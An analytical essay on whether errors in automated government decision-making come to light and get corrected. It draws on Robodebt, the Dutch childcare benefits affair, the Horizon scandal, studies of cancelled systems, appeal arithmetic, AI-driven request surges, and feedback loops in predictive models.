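Agencies can make people record their own judgement before they see the software's advice. In *To trust or to think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other "cognitive forcing" designs, such as making people wait for the advice, on 199 online participants making choices about healthy meals. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But they least liked the designs that helped them most, so staff may resist them. The extra work also reduces the savings from automation, which is a reason to limit the method to a random sample of cases and to decisions that would do serious harm if wrong.

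Software can also use the person's first answer to determine whether to offer advice at all. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports that people who received advice only when it was likely to improve on their own prediction were more accurate, and responded more to the advice they got, than people who received it every time. People who repeatedly saw the algorithm's assessments began to imitate it, which could pass its weaknesses on to them. The drawback for an agency is that the software has to predict when it is likely to be more accurate than the official, and those predictions may be least reliable in unusual cases.

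Seeding deals with the boredom of looking for something rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. This is another reason to expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves. In the group's later experiments, people found more rare targets after short bursts of searching with many targets and feedback on each answer. Airport security uses a related method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts.

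A housing office could put files with known errors among the real ones and tell each official straight away whether she had caught them. It would have to remove the files before they affected anyone. The test files would keep officials alert and show the office what share of errors its reviewers catch, a figure Article 14 doesn't require. Most of the evidence for seeding files this way comes from searching images, so it may work less well with long written files. It also tests only for mistakes that somebody has thought of. If nobody in the office knew that the model misreads shared leases, the test files wouldn't include one.

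## Do wrong decisions come to light and get reversed?

If nobody in the housing office knows that its model misreads shared leases, the office will have to learn of the error from the families it refuses. The third premise of the argument for entrenchment is that, once an agency automates, errors that its reviewers miss are less likely to reach anyone who can change the rule. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing the same agency before and after automation. The best evidence comes from official inquiries into large failures, because investigators could demand documents and work out who knew what, and when.

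### Robodebt

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid it, began comparing the earnings people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why online, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given. It then charged the person for any fortnight in which that average was too high for the benefit they had received. For example, someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half a year and claim benefits while out of work for the other half. If her employer reported the $26,000 as a full year's income, the software would treat her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight.

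According to the royal commission findings in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, staff had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. They had also examined files and asked employers for information. Under the new scheme, soon known as Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, and the department could add a 10 per cent penalty.

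The first warning came in November 2014, before the scheme began, when an official in the separate department that sets social security policy wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Legal advice to his department that month reached the same conclusion, but the lawyers' magazine LSJ reports that there is no evidence anyone passed it to DHS at the time. The proposal that ministers considered in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said the method of calculating overpayments would stay the same. A pilot then suggested that about 60 per cent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Staff complained throughout 2016, while their managers briefed the minister on the number of reviews and the money saved.

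People who thought their debts were wrong could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. DHS could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, which would have made the cases public. It did not appeal Carney's decisions or similar ones that followed, and kept averaging other people's income. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that almost nobody outside the department learned of the rulings because the first tier sat in private. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister in the next government said the tribunal had questioned averaging in at least 424 cases.

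The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the agency's appeals branch told the commission she had not read a key ruling, because a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions a year for each member of staff, which does not sound impossible. But the branch only needed a way to pick out the few rulings that affected thousands of other debts.

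The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in early 2017 and might have stopped it then, but the policy department concealed its 2014 legal advice and told the Ombudsman that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's later *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six people referred to the Commission over Robodebt engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, noted in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) that one had misled the Ombudsman and the other had misled a department while officials were preparing the scheme.

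A lawsuit in a public court finally brought about a correction. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, first sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, but the agency cut her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. The service then took Deanna Amato's case to the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government admitted that her debt was unlawful. It stopped relying on averaging alone that month, five years after the first warning and 32 months after Carney's first decision. It later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

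### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to account for it afterwards. Between 2004 and 2019 the tax office stopped payments to tens of thousands of parents and demanded all the money back, sometimes over very small mistakes, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). A parent who had paid slightly less than her own share of a nursery bill could lose the whole year's benefit. The office treated dual nationality as a risk factor, and from 2013 it used a machine-learning model to choose which applications officials should check.

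NL Times reported from the later parliamentary hearings that the National Ombudsman had been publishing warnings about the government's harsh fraud policy since 2010. The member of parliament Renske Leijten said in DutchNews' *Renske Leijten* (2020) that ordinary civil servants could see what was happening to parents, but their superiors ignored them. In March 2017 a legal adviser at the tax office wrote that the office had treated one group of parents unlawfully and owed them compensation. Parliament did not learn of her memo until 2020.

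Parents also went to court, but their appeals failed for a different reason from those in Australia. The rulings were public, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held for years that the law required the tax office to reclaim the full amount. It abandoned this reading in October 2019, about nine years after the Ombudsman's first warning. By then, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws had made the affair widely known, and Leijten and her colleague Pieter Omtzigt had spent years extracting documents from ministers.

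A parliamentary committee found in December 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part, according to DutchNews' *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The cabinet resigned the following month. Although the practice had stopped, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation in 2024, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). Meanwhile, the finance ministry paid €30,000 or more to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to sources and internal documents reported in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If that report is right, these payments came to at least €600 million. An office that can't tell whom it wronged must either make victims prove their cases again or pay some people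 by mistake.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in 1999. The Post Office's local branches belong to subpostmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster repay it, and it prosecuted many who couldn't. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) writes that courts reportedly convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the system.

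Those trials took place under a new rule of evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. Its repeal took effect in 2000, as the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains. Courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

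In principle a defendant needs little evidence to displace the presumption that a computer system is reliable, after which the prosecution must prove that it is. But the useful evidence was in error records that belonged to the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu. A subpostmaster usually had only a screen showing that money was missing. To obtain the records, she had to persuade a court that the software might be faulty, which she could not do without them.

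Subpostmasters began reporting unexplained shortfalls around 2000. Helpline staff told many of them that nobody else had the problem. In 2009 the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven subpostmasters' accounts of such shortfalls, and in 2013 investigators hired by the Post Office reported faults in the Horizon software. The Post Office had largely stopped prosecuting subpostmasters by 2015 but went on defending the software. The criminal courts should have tested the evidence but had failed to do so for fifteen years.

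A civil action succeeded where they had not. In December 2019, according to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*, a High Court judge ruled that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. The 555 claimants had obtained money from a commercial litigation funder, and legal and funding costs took most of their £57.75 million settlement. People with convictions still had to appeal separately, and by January 2024 the courts had overturned fewer than a hundred convictions. That month a television drama about the affair caused public outrage. On 24 May 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions that met its conditions.

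The presumption has been slower to change than the convictions. The IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), published that December, set out reforms that lawyers and computer scientists had drawn up at the Ministry of Justice's request. The ministry did not open its own call for evidence until January 2025. The foreword to the ministry's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the presumption as current law. The call ended in April 2025, and the government's website still listed it as closed in September 2026. The ministry has worried that requiring proof for every device would slow trials. According to EWI, a body for expert witnesses, it is considering a rule that would cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records.

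### How much was the software?

None of these systems was modern AI. Robodebt used division, Horizon kept accounts, and the Dutch machine-learning model chose files for officials to examine. One witness told the Dutch inquiry that the decisions "were not automated" and that someone had made each one deliberately. Software could not have stopped anyone in these offices from admitting the mistake. In all three countries, people who knew about serious problems defended the system, withheld what they knew, or failed to pass it on.

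Software still made Robodebt much larger. DHS staff had been examining about 20,000 mismatched files for each financial year. The scheme's first stage covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, or roughly 14 times as many per year. DHS could never have assigned enough staff to do this by hand, and some would probably have refused to charge people on such evidence. In Horizon, the software itself produced the false evidence. Software played a smaller part in the Netherlands, because the demand for full repayment came from how officials and judges read the law.

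The cases give limited support to the idea that automation hides errors. Carney could see what was wrong with averaging as soon as somebody showed him the calculation, and hundreds of recipients complained successfully. The agency learned of the errors, but the information went no further. Modern AI could also make errors harder to find and challenge, because a learned model or an AI agent may not contain a rule as simple as "divide by 26" for a tribunal to examine.

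The clearest parallel with AI-run administration is how these agencies handled people who objected. Each person faced the system alone, had to prove a negative, and saw only her own file, while the agency saw all the files and could settle the awkward cases. The agency's advantages don't depend on the type of software, but software that lets fewer staff handle more cases is likely to increase them.

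### Systems that officials stopped

The British government cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to adjust the grades teachers had predicted, so that each school's results would resemble its results in earlier years. When students received their A-level grades on Thursday 13 August, the model had lowered almost 40 per cent of the teachers' predictions. Very small classes largely kept the teachers' grades, which favoured private schools. Students protested, and members of the governing party complained to ministers. Ofqual published rules for appeals on Saturday 15 August and withdrew them within hours. On Monday 17 August the government dropped the model and gave students their teachers' grades if these were higher.

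The correction was fast, but the new grades were not clearly accurate. The original grades had been unfair to some students. The teachers' predictions that replaced them were generous to most, and were far better than the results of any earlier year group. The correction also came too late for some students who had already lost university places.

Amsterdam stopped a system before it could do much harm. The city built a machine-learning model, Smart Check, to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate for possible fraud or error, and tested it for bias before using it. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* reported in 2025 that in a live pilot in 2023, the model did no better than caseworkers and treated some groups worse than others, so the city abandoned it. A council of welfare recipients had opposed the project from an early stage. No lawsuit was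 needed, because the city had set out to learn whether the model worked and was prepared to accept that it didn't.

Decisions by public bodies to pause, cancel or ban automated systems are not rare. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 systems that had been stopped in one of these ways in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The researchers, mostly at the British research group Data Justice Lab, asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents in 2020. They recorded every reason they found for each decision, so one system can be counted under several reasons.

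| Reason for stopping | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Agency doubted that it was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy or fairness | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |

In half the cases, officials themselves doubted that the system worked. This was the most common reason, and it supports the view that agencies can correct themselves. But 18 of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, in places that may never have used the technology. Only 31 systems were stopped after an agency had put them into full use. Of these, 17 had attracted critical or investigative press coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. Agencies seem to need more outside pressure to stop a system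 once it is running.

The study can't show what share of faulty systems gets stopped. Redden and colleagues found the cancelled systems because somebody had written about them, and few governments publish a list of the systems they run. Counts of failures and cancellations miss harmful systems that nobody has noticed, which also made Niu's comparison of recorded incidents across countries hard to interpret.

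### Why some corrections are faster

The exam model and Robodebt both applied a crude statistical rule to hundreds of thousands of people, but the exam model lasted four days and Robodebt lasted more than four years. The students all learned their grades on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. Robodebt's recipients received separate demands over several years, and many assumed the department had better records than they did.

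Public sympathy helped too. Nobody suspected the students of anything, and some of their parents had influence with ministers. The Australian and Dutch systems accused people of taking money they weren't owed, while politicians were competing to be tough on benefit fraud. A system that makes accusations weakens the people best placed to expose it. The subpostmasters, for example, had been respected in their communities but lost that respect when they were accused of theft.

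Institutions can also resist correction when they have more to lose by admitting the mistake. The British government could change grades without returning any money, although universities had to find extra places. Australia had counted on Robodebt's savings in its budget, and the longer the scheme ran, the more the government would have to repay. The Post Office faced possible compensation claims and damage to its reputation as a prosecutor. Legal help can overcome this resistance, as it did for Amato, but most people with a debt of a few thousand dollars can't pay for a test case that costs far more.

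Five cases can't show which of these differences matters most. Visibility is a plausible candidate, because people can't act together until they know that they share a problem. Dutch civil liberties groups avoided that difficulty when they challenged SyRI, a government system that linked personal data to look for fraud. They sued on everyone's behalf, so nobody first had to discover that the system had flagged them. A court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the law behind SyRI violated human rights, and the government stopped using the system.

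### The arithmetic of appeals

Appeals can be very accurate and still leave most mistakes in place. If an agency makes *W* wrong decisions, people appeal against a share *a* of them, and reviewers reverse a share *s* of those, then

*wrong decisions left standing = W × (1 − a × s)*

Suppose a hypothetical agency makes 100,000 wrong decisions. If people appeal 5 per cent of them and win 80 per cent of those appeals, reviewers reverse 4,000 decisions and 96,000 remain. A perfect appeal body would still leave 95,000. Doubling the number of appeals, with the same success rate, would leave 92,000.

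The invented rates are close to those in Medicare Advantage, the part of American public health insurance for older people that private insurers run. The health policy organisation KFF found that the insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those. That makes about 306,000 reversals and leaves some 2.9 million refusals unchanged. Many of these were presumably correct, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, but the appeals don't show how many were wrong.

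If all 100,000 wrong decisions come from one condition in the software, a court ruling against that condition, rather than against an individual decision, can correct all of them, including the 95,000 that nobody appealed. When 400 caseworkers each make their own mistakes, a ruling that corrects one caseworker's mistake does nothing about those of the other 399.

Suppose that each of the 5,000 appeals had only a one in a thousand chance of producing such a judgment, independently of the others. The chance of at least one would be

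*1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993*

The appeals aren't independent, so a bad uniform rule can survive more often than the "almost never" these figures imply. The same agency is on the other side of every case and can decide how each one ends. It can cancel the debt of anyone with a good lawyer, as happened to Masterton, or accept a defeat in private, as DHS did after Carney's decisions. As a result, 5,000 appeals may have no better chance of changing the rule than one. A judgment can also confirm a bad rule for everybody, as the Council of State's did.

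The general remedy also requires the agency to reopen old cases. A court may declare a condition unlawful without ordering this, and the agency can find the affected cases only if it kept good enough records. This is easiest with a written rule, because the agency can correct the rule and run the old files through it again. If an AI agent misread leases in only some cases, a judge could rule against the misreading, but someone would still have to examine the files to find the errors.

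### Notice, reasons and a human decision

Rights in administrative law could help with several of these difficulties, some more than others. A right to a human decision would have helped least, because people were already making the decisions. Dutch officials signed the repayment demands, and magistrates, judges and juries convicted the subpostmasters. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects, but an office can often avoid the restriction by having an official make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this workaround in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Even when an official does take part, the experiments on human review suggest that they may not catch the error.

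Notice and reasons are more useful because they let people compare cases. If every Robodebt letter had explained that the department had divided the person's annual income by the number of fortnights, recipients, journalists and lawyers could have recognised the same mistake in thousands of letters. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in certain decisions. But a family could learn that its "tenancy type" counted against it and still not know that the model rejects almost everyone with a shared lease.

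The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) therefore recommended changes beyond the individual letter. It said that people should have a clear way to seek review, that agencies should publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and that an official body should be able to audit automated decisions. The commission also wanted Services Australia, which took over from DHS, to identify tribunal rulings with wide consequences and bring them to senior officials' attention. It wanted the tribunal's successor to publish such rulings. It asked the government to consider the public value of legal aid commissions and community legal centres when it next reviewed their funding.

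Publishing significant rulings seems especially valuable because it counters the method DHS used to keep averaging in place, and it costs little. The Australian Government accepted the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Yet in March 2026 Chaney was still calling for a law on automated decisions, and by then the agencies had unlawfully cancelled hundreds of people's payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework.

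### When complaining becomes cheap

The appeal rate in the arithmetic is low partly because appealing is hard. People must learn that they can appeal, find the documents and write something that sounds legally competent. Language models can help with all of this, and public offices are beginning to notice. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "agentic flooding" as an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a service. The paper counts ordinary chatbots as agents if they can use tools such as web search.

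Schmitz and colleagues used language models to search 12 countries for affected services and checked the results themselves. From 2,288 candidates they kept 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement by officials or a reputable outside source that AI was responsible. Officials blamed AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. The researchers did not test these claims independently.

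In 87 per cent of the cases, people used a language model to write text and did the rest by hand. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attribute most of a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Dutch municipalities received surges of objections to property valuations, and Brazilian officials found AI-generated medical certificates in claims for disability benefit. Most users appeared to be acting in good faith.

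Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the surges, nor do they estimate how common they are. Officials who recognise a chatbot's style may blame it for a rise that has other causes, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Only 25 of the cases have figures over time. But the method misses surges that nobody has publicly connected with AI. Short online forms, for example, look much the same whether a person or a chatbot fills them in. The evidence makes flooding likely in at least some services but does not show how large it is.

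A surge of appeals could greatly help people who received wrong decisions. If chatbots triple the appeal rate in the invented agency from 5 to 15 per cent, and people still win 80 per cent of the time, the agency reverses 12,000 wrong decisions instead of 4,000. But if it has enough staff to hear only 6,000 appeals a year, it reverses 4,800, and 9,000 families wait. Appeals from people whom the agency refused correctly would lengthen the queue further. In the German courts, there is no evidence that AI has improved claimants' chances.

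Governments had responded in 56 per cent of the 84 cases, usually with small measures. In 14 cases they made requests harder to submit. Japanese authorities, for instance, blocked particular internet addresses from submitting to a public consultation, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect such barriers to work, as they did in earlier surges, and expect agencies to choose them first in an emergency because they are quick to introduce. They also warn that barriers mostly deter poorer people and those who struggle with technology.

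A fee that cut appeals in the invented agency back to 5,000 would clear the queue but again leave 96,000 wrong decisions uncorrected. The agency might become worse at finding its mistakes than before, because the fee would deter people who couldn't pay rather than people with weak cases. Many jurisdictions forbid fees for applying for welfare, but appeals and requests for documents may not have the same protection. Freedom of information requests are particularly important because campaigners and journalists use them to find out what rule a system applies.

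Digital identity checks are a less damaging barrier. Schmitz and colleagues recommend them for exposed services because an agency could use them to limit how many requests one person submits without charging anybody. They would not help with a single 4,000-page appeal, and people without the right documents would need another way to submit requests. Schmitz and colleagues also want governments to find out now which services are vulnerable and which responses are legal, since redesigning a service takes too long once the requests are arriving.

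In 21 cases the government introduced AI tools of its own, such as software that analyses large numbers of public comments. For appeals, such tools could be better than more staff at finding mistakes that affect many people. If 9,000 of the 15,000 appellants mention a shared lease, software that groups appeals by subject could show the housing office its mistake within a week. A caseworker who read 40 of the appeals would not have seen how common the problem was. Having so many appeals would then make it possible to correct the rule, even though there are too many to correct case by case.

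If software that answers appeals shares the first model's errors, it could reject the same families again within seconds, and its speed would look like an improvement in the office's statistics. An agency could reduce this danger by letting software grant appeals but requiring an official to refuse them. However, officials would need time to read the files, and the office bought the software because they lacked that time.

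## Do automated decisions produce their own supporting evidence?

The fourth premise of the argument for entrenchment is that automated decisions tend to produce their own supporting evidence, by shaping the records an agency later uses to judge or retrain its system. Researchers call this a feedback loop. For example, an office that uses software to decide both claims and appeals could cite the small number of successful appeals as proof that it seldom refuses anyone wrongly. Researchers have proved that feedback loops can occur in mathematical models and have simulated them on computers, but few have looked for them in real public offices.

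### Learning only from the cases someone checks

Suppose a housing office receives claims from 100,000 families a year and can investigate 2,000 of them for fraud. It chooses the 2,000 that its model scores as riskiest. By the end of the year it knows which of those families committed fraud, but it has learned nothing about the other 98,000. If it refits the model to these results, the new version will be based on almost no information about the kinds of family the old one scored as safe.

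This is the selective labels problem. The agency learns the true outcome, or "label", only for the cases it selected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A court can find out whether a defendant it released commits another crime, but not whether a defendant it detained would have committed one.

Human investigators create the same gap. If they mostly check market traders, they will mostly find fraud among market traders, and a model trained on their files will reproduce the pattern. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that Rotterdam used a model the consulting firm Accenture had trained on people the city had already investigated. Amsterdam also trained its abandoned Smart Check model on past investigations. More than half of those files were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent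 of welfare recipients, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

The gap can mislead a model badly even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with an extreme example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. In lending terms, suppose every applicant would repay, but the lender accepts only the one in ten who have some particular trait. The lender sees all of them repay and learns nothing about the rest. A model retrained on these loans treats the trait as the strongest possible sign of a good borrower, although the trait makes no difference to repayment. The example shows how large the error can get, but it does not establish the error's usual size.

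### The urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn of coloured balls to show how retraining can make such a gap worse. A police force has one officer and two districts, red and black. Each morning it draws a ball, sends the officer to the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the force adds another ball of the same colour. The force therefore uses the same balls to record past crime and to decide where to look next.

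Suppose a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in the red district and an 11 per cent chance in the black one. If a share *x* of the balls is black, the expected share of black among newly added balls is

*11x / (11x + 10(1 − x))*

When half the balls in the urn are black, 52.4 per cent of new balls are black. This is the correct share of patrols for the district that black balls represent, because it has 11 of every 21 crimes. But once the urn itself is 52.4 per cent black, 54.8 per cent of new balls are black, and at 60 per cent, 62.3 per cent are. Each crime found in a district makes finding another there more likely, much as each adopter made further adoption more likely in Arthur's model of competing technologies. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run nearly all patrols go to the district with more crime. If the two districts have equal crime rates, chance decides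 the final shares, and starting from one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

This drift can be very slow, however. Without random variation, an urn that starts with 50 balls of each colour and has these two rates would need more than a trillion finds to become 90 per cent black. The drift is much faster when the rates differ more, or when the software discards old records so that recent finds count for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in the two parts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents, and gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every day. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7 per cent of patrols to one area, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there.

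Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the crimes found in the district that gets more patrols. If the officer goes to the red district 90 per cent of the time, the force ignores 90 per cent of the crimes found there and 10 per cent of those found in the black district. With equal crime rates, it then records equal numbers, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. Giving each recorded crime less weight the more often police visit the district has the same effect. In the simulations, the corrected system settled near the right shares. But the proof assumes that patrols find crime in proportion to how much there is, and they warn that the correction may fail otherwise.

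Crimes that residents report also restrain the loop, because a burglary victim calls the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, giving reports and patrol finds equal weight would send 53.6 per cent of patrols to the black district, which is only slightly too many. This result assumes that residents in both districts report crime equally reliably, which they may not.

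In welfare fraud, kinds of claim correspond to districts, investigations to patrols, and confirmed overpayments to finds. The loop may be harder to stop here, since overpayments have no victims who notice them and call. The nearest equivalent is tip-offs from neighbours, who have prejudices of their own. The repair may also be impossible. Police who choose districts by a weighted random draw still visit the quieter one sometimes, but an office that investigates only claims above a fixed score never checks the others, so it has no results from them to give extra weight to.

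### A model that fits the data it creates

Predictions can also change the outcomes they are about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give two everyday examples. If a video site predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, she is more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it becomes busy.

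In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed a theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. Retraining an agency's model means choosing the settings that best fit the data that appeared while the previous version was in use. A model is stable if it is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining doesn't change it.

Repeated retraining is certain to reach a single stable model if

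*ε × β / γ < 1*

Here *ε* is the most that the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. *β* measures how strongly a shift in the data pulls on the settings, and *γ* measures how fast the fit gets worse as the settings move away from the best ones. If people react only mildly to the model and the best fit is sharply defined, each retraining brings the settings closer to the stable point. After *k* rounds, the remaining distance is at most *(εβ/γ)ᵏ* times the original. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle.

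An invented case shows what a stable model might look like in the housing office. Suppose investigators who expect more fraud look harder and treat more honest slips as deliberate, so that

*recorded fraud rate = 4% + ½ × predicted fraud rate*

The office starts by predicting 4 per cent and records 6. It retrains the model to predict 6 and records 7, then 7.5, then 7.75. The process settles at 8 per cent, because 4 plus half of 8 is 8. The recorded fraud rate doubles even though families behave the same way throughout. If the office had started by predicting 20 per cent, the rate would have come down to 8. For a model that minimises squared error, *β* and *γ* are both 1 and *ε* is one half, so each round halves the remaining distance to 8 per cent.

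At 8 per cent, the predictions match the records, so an auditor who compared the two would find nothing wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never contradict the model. The office would have to investigate some families without using the predictions to learn that it would record only 4 per cent that way.

A loop can also make a problem look too small. If the predictions lead to checks that deter fraud, the recorded rate might be 8 per cent minus half the predicted rate. With retraining, the predicted rate would settle at about 5.3 per cent, and a manager who mistook this for the rate without checks might cut them and see fraud rise. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is doing good. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions are always achievable,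 however they affect outcomes, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

### Looking for loops in real agencies

The case for runaway loops still rests mostly on simulations. Before Ensign and colleagues, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated drug policing in Oakland and found that the software kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), simulated police in Baltimore were spread fairly evenly on the first day and were concentrated about a year later. These results depend on the programmers' assumptions about crime, reporting and patrols.

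In a Los Angeles field experiment, the ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days when an algorithm chose the police's target areas and days when a crime analyst did (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*). Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map with 20 small target areas. Whether the algorithm or the analyst drew the map was decided at random each day, and the officers didn't know which had drawn it. Arrests in the target areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but more crime occurred in those areas, and arrests per crime did not rise significantly in any division.

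That algorithm used burglaries and car thefts that the public had reported, so the patrols' own arrests did not feed into it. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be justified for systems that use arrests or focus on offences where officers have more discretion. The experiment also could not show a slow drift, because it switched between maps from day to day and a gradual change in the records would have affected both maps. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, several of the researchers who wrote the 2015 study of the trials' effect on crime had a financial stake in PredPol, the company selling the software.

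In 2013, Chicago police began using a list of 426 people whom a model had ranked as most likely to be involved in gun violence, based partly on arrest records. Jessica Saunders and colleagues reported in 2016 that people on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for one. They suggested that detectives had used the list to find suspects. Such arrests could have made the list look accurate and raised people's later scores, though the researchers did not test either effect.

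For about a decade, Wisconsin had given schools a dropout-risk score for each pupil. Perdomo and others found in 2023 that the scores ranked pupils accurately. The warnings might have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out zero effect. If teachers barely act on a prediction, it can't do much to create its own supporting evidence.

In Amsterdam, bias appears to have reversed direction twice rather than steadily growing. Caseworkers seemed to wrongly investigate Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, but the model trained on past investigations wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. After the city adjusted the training data to correct this, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often in the live pilot. The city stopped before retraining the model on its own choices, so no feedback loop formed. Lighthouse Reports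 could trace these reversals because the city had investigators recheck flagged cases and then shared the results.

No published study seems to have followed a complete loop in a public office, from a wrong prediction to a misleading record to a worse prediction. Beraja and colleagues found a self-reinforcing cycle in Chinese purchases of facial recognition, but it did not depend on mistaken records. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that loops are rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that researchers have seldom been able to examine how deployed systems behave inside public bodies. Also, if a loop made an agency's records always match its predictions, the agency would have no suspicious figures to publish.

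### Files written by language models

Language models could create feedback loops even in agencies that never train a model of their own. Suppose a family is two weeks late in telling the housing office that it has taken in a lodger. A language model summarises the file and writes that the family "failed to disclose" the lodger. The next year, a second system uses the summary to mark the family as a fraud risk, and a third mentions the risk in a letter to the school meals office. An official who opens the file finds three documents that agree, but all three depend on the mistake in the summary.

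Parts of this chain already exist, such as the British Home Office's sometimes faulty AI summaries of asylum interviews and the Emirates' policy of sharing records between agencies. But no published study seems to have measured how often such mistakes pass from one government system to the next, so the rest of the chain is conjecture. Officials were also copying one another's errors from file to file long before AI. An agency can limit the danger by marking AI-written passages, linking each statement to the original document, and having later systems read the original.

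Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that they had trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on text generated by the first, and so on. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare material disappears first. If one housing file in a thousand involves a shared lease and each new model learns from 1,000 files generated by the last, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the first batch contains no shared leases. A model trained only on that batch has no examples of shared leases to learn from.

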